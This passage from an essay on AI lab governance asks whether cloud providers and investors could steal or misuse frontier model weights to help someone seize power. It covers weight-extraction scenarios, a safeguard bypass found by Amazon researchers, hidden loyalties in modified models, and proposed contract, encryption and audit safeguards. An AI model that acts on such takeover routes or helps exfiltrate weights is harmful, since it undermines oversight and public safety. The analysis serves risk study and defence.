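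Habryka reasoned that copies of Claude's weights are probably in many ordinary data centres, because Amazon and Google offer the model in many regions. A senior executive at either company could order a team to extract a copy, and the company's staff could give that team access to the machines and alter the access records. He thought that a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

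Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same level of protection wherever it deployed its models, but would not discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee said the policy did not cover this threat and doubted that any cloud company had a team for stealing from its partners.

They also disagreed about how many people could access the weights. Habryka thought that 2,000 to 3,000 people, including data centre staff, had access to systems that process them. The Anthropic employee did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Both may be right, because a technician can have access to a machine without permission to read its memory.

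Anthropic has since replaced the policy, but the problem of physical access remains. Encryption can reduce it if the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip and the laboratory controls the keys. Anthropic has published a design for such a system. Habryka believed most of the design's measures were not yet standard in data centres.

A cloud company would risk a great deal by stealing weights. In a Twitter debate with Habryka, Max Hodak argued that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, that executives could go to prison, and that the damage to Microsoft would far exceed any gain. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had committed fraud over its cars' emissions with less to gain.

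He gave an example in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, theft makes having it 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught is 10 percent. The expected gain is then 3 percent of the company's value, so theft would pay unless getting caught cost Microsoft more than 30 percent of its value. If getting caught cost half its value, the expected loss would be 5 percent, which is more than the expected gain even without counting the risk of prison.

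Habryka agreed that theft was unlikely, even though he was arguing that the danger was real. He guessed there was about a 6 percent chance that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

The usual deterrents would be weaker in a power grab, because someone who expected to control the government might not worry about prosecution or the company's share price. A cloud provider could also use a stolen copy of a model more easily than most thieves could, because it already has suitable chips and may be able to copy the software that runs the model.

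However, the stolen copy would not improve by itself. As the laboratory released better models, the thieves would have to steal again or develop their own to keep up. Custody of the weights is most dangerous when a laboratory has a large lead, because even one copy could then give its holder abilities that nobody else had.

Amazon's and Google's physical custody of model weights therefore matters more to the risk of someone seizing power than any published term in their contracts. Microsoft's licence matters more than its custody, because the licence permits it to use the OpenAI weights it holds.

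### Whether blocking and resistance would be enough

Most of the investors' leverage lets them block or delay a laboratory. Microsoft can refuse to sell OpenAI more computing capacity than it has promised, but it can't order OpenAI to train a model that spies on journalists. This is a good reason to doubt that an investor could direct a laboratory's staff to help with a power grab.

Someone trying to seize power may only need to keep others from acting. If a board wants to dismiss the laboratory's chief executive and move the laboratory's work to new servers, a supplier can protect the executive by delaying the servers. An investor with a licence to the model can use it without the laboratory's staff, so it doesn't need to direct the laboratory.

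Employees may refuse to help, and they can warn the public. OpenAI's employees showed real power in 2023 when they stopped the board from removing Altman, but they used it to support their chief executive. Employees can resist only what they know about, and a company that replaced many of them with AI would have fewer people to object.

Shareholders have good reason to object to a plot to seize power, since it could destroy the value of their company. Microsoft's shareholders could sue its directors or vote against them, but they would first have to discover the plot, and both usually take months. Shareholders are therefore better able to discourage a long plan than to stop one already under way.

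Competition between laboratories may be the best protection against someone seizing power. If five companies have models of similar strength, a government can use one company's models to defend itself against another company, and a laboratory that loses one cloud provider can turn to another. This protection depends on the models staying close in strength. It also fails if the government itself is behind the plot and can pressure every company at once.

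These obstacles differ in strength across the three cases. Executives at Microsoft would have to deceive their own colleagues and overcome competitors and the state. A chief executive with his staff's support would face only his board and anyone still able to help the board. A president could already command soldiers and officials, so he would need the least from the investor's contract.

### Investors as a check on founders

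Limiting investors' rights does not necessarily reduce the risk of someone seizing power. If Amazon and Google had ordinary votes in Anthropic, they could oppose the founders and perhaps elect a director who asked difficult questions. According to Protos, Anthropic told buyers of its Class A shares that they could not change the result of a general vote "regardless of how they vote".

The seven founders have also stayed together since leaving OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Their unity may make the company more stable, but it makes them less dependable as a check on one another. If four founders supported a misuse of Claude, neither Amazon nor Google could outvote them.

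The Trust could still replace most of the directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees might handle a financial scandal well but miss the misuse of an unreleased model, which they would need their own technical staff to find.

A cloud provider has such staff. Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to BetaKit's *Canadians can once again access Anthropic’s Fable after US lifts ban*, Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same software weaknesses. Even if the danger was small, Anthropic responded to Amazon's test by training a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks similar requests.

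A supplier may also notice a sudden change in how a laboratory uses its servers, which an outside shareholder could not detect from the annual accounts. The supplier could then ask for an explanation or refuse to provide more servers.

But investors care about their returns and may not oppose misuse that makes money or pleases the government. During the Pentagon dispute, several of Anthropic's investors wanted a compromise over restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those restrictions would make it harder for a government to use Claude in a power grab, so the investors were pushing against a safeguard.

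An investor that can vote but has no access to the model weights would be a safer check than one that holds the weights without a vote, because it could oppose the founders openly but could not run the model itself. It would still be a poor substitute for trustees or auditors who have no financial interest in the laboratory and can inspect what it does with its strongest models.

### Contract terms and disclosures that would lower the risk

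The easiest improvement would be for the companies to disclose who may hold, run and change a laboratory's models. Microsoft and OpenAI could publish their terms on unreleased models, modified versions and the end of the licence without revealing prices. They would lose some flexibility, because the public could hold them to those terms. A list of where the weights are stored would help thieves, so the companies should give it only to a regulator or an auditor.

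A licence could require an independent test for hidden loyalties and weakened safeguards before the investor deploys a modified model in a government or other important institutions. This would delay Microsoft's products, and the test might miss a well-hidden loyalty. An outside tester would be better than OpenAI, which would see a competitor's unreleased products and could delay them for commercial reasons.

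The investor's own use of the models should also have limits. OpenAI's ordinary customers must follow usage rules, but the public terms do not show whether similar rules bind Microsoft. A contract could require Microsoft to keep records of large internal uses and let an auditor read them. The auditor would then learn about confidential projects, and Microsoft would probably want something in return.

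The laboratory could protect weights in a provider's data centre by keeping the encryption keys and requiring two people from different companies to approve any copy. This would need suitable chips and a lot of engineering. Repairs would take longer, and a mistake with the keys could interrupt service for every customer. These controls would not prevent misuse by the laboratory's chief executive, so it would need similar controls on its own staff.

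A supply contract could require the provider to keep existing servers running while a laboratory's board and chief executive are in dispute, and to take instructions only from the lawful board. The provider might then have to serve a company whose leaders it distrusts. A promise not to hire the laboratory's staff during a dispute would protect the board further, but it would restrict employees who had done nothing wrong and could break competition or employment law.

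The contract could require the provider, where the law allows, to tell the laboratory at once about any government demand and to insist on a written order that a court can review. The provider would then have a reason to refuse if officials threatened it informally. The drawback would be delay in a real emergency, when officials might need to stop a dangerous model within hours. An emergency exception could let the provider suspend service for a few days without handing over the weights, but a government could abuse the exception by declaring an emergency.

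Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing access to the strongest models among several organisations, so that no small group has sole access. A laboratory could give a legislature, a court-appointed expert or an allied government the same access that its investor has. They could use the model through the laboratory's servers, so they would not need copies of the weights. But more users would mean more opportunities for misuse, and the laboratory could still end the new users' access unless a contract prevented it.
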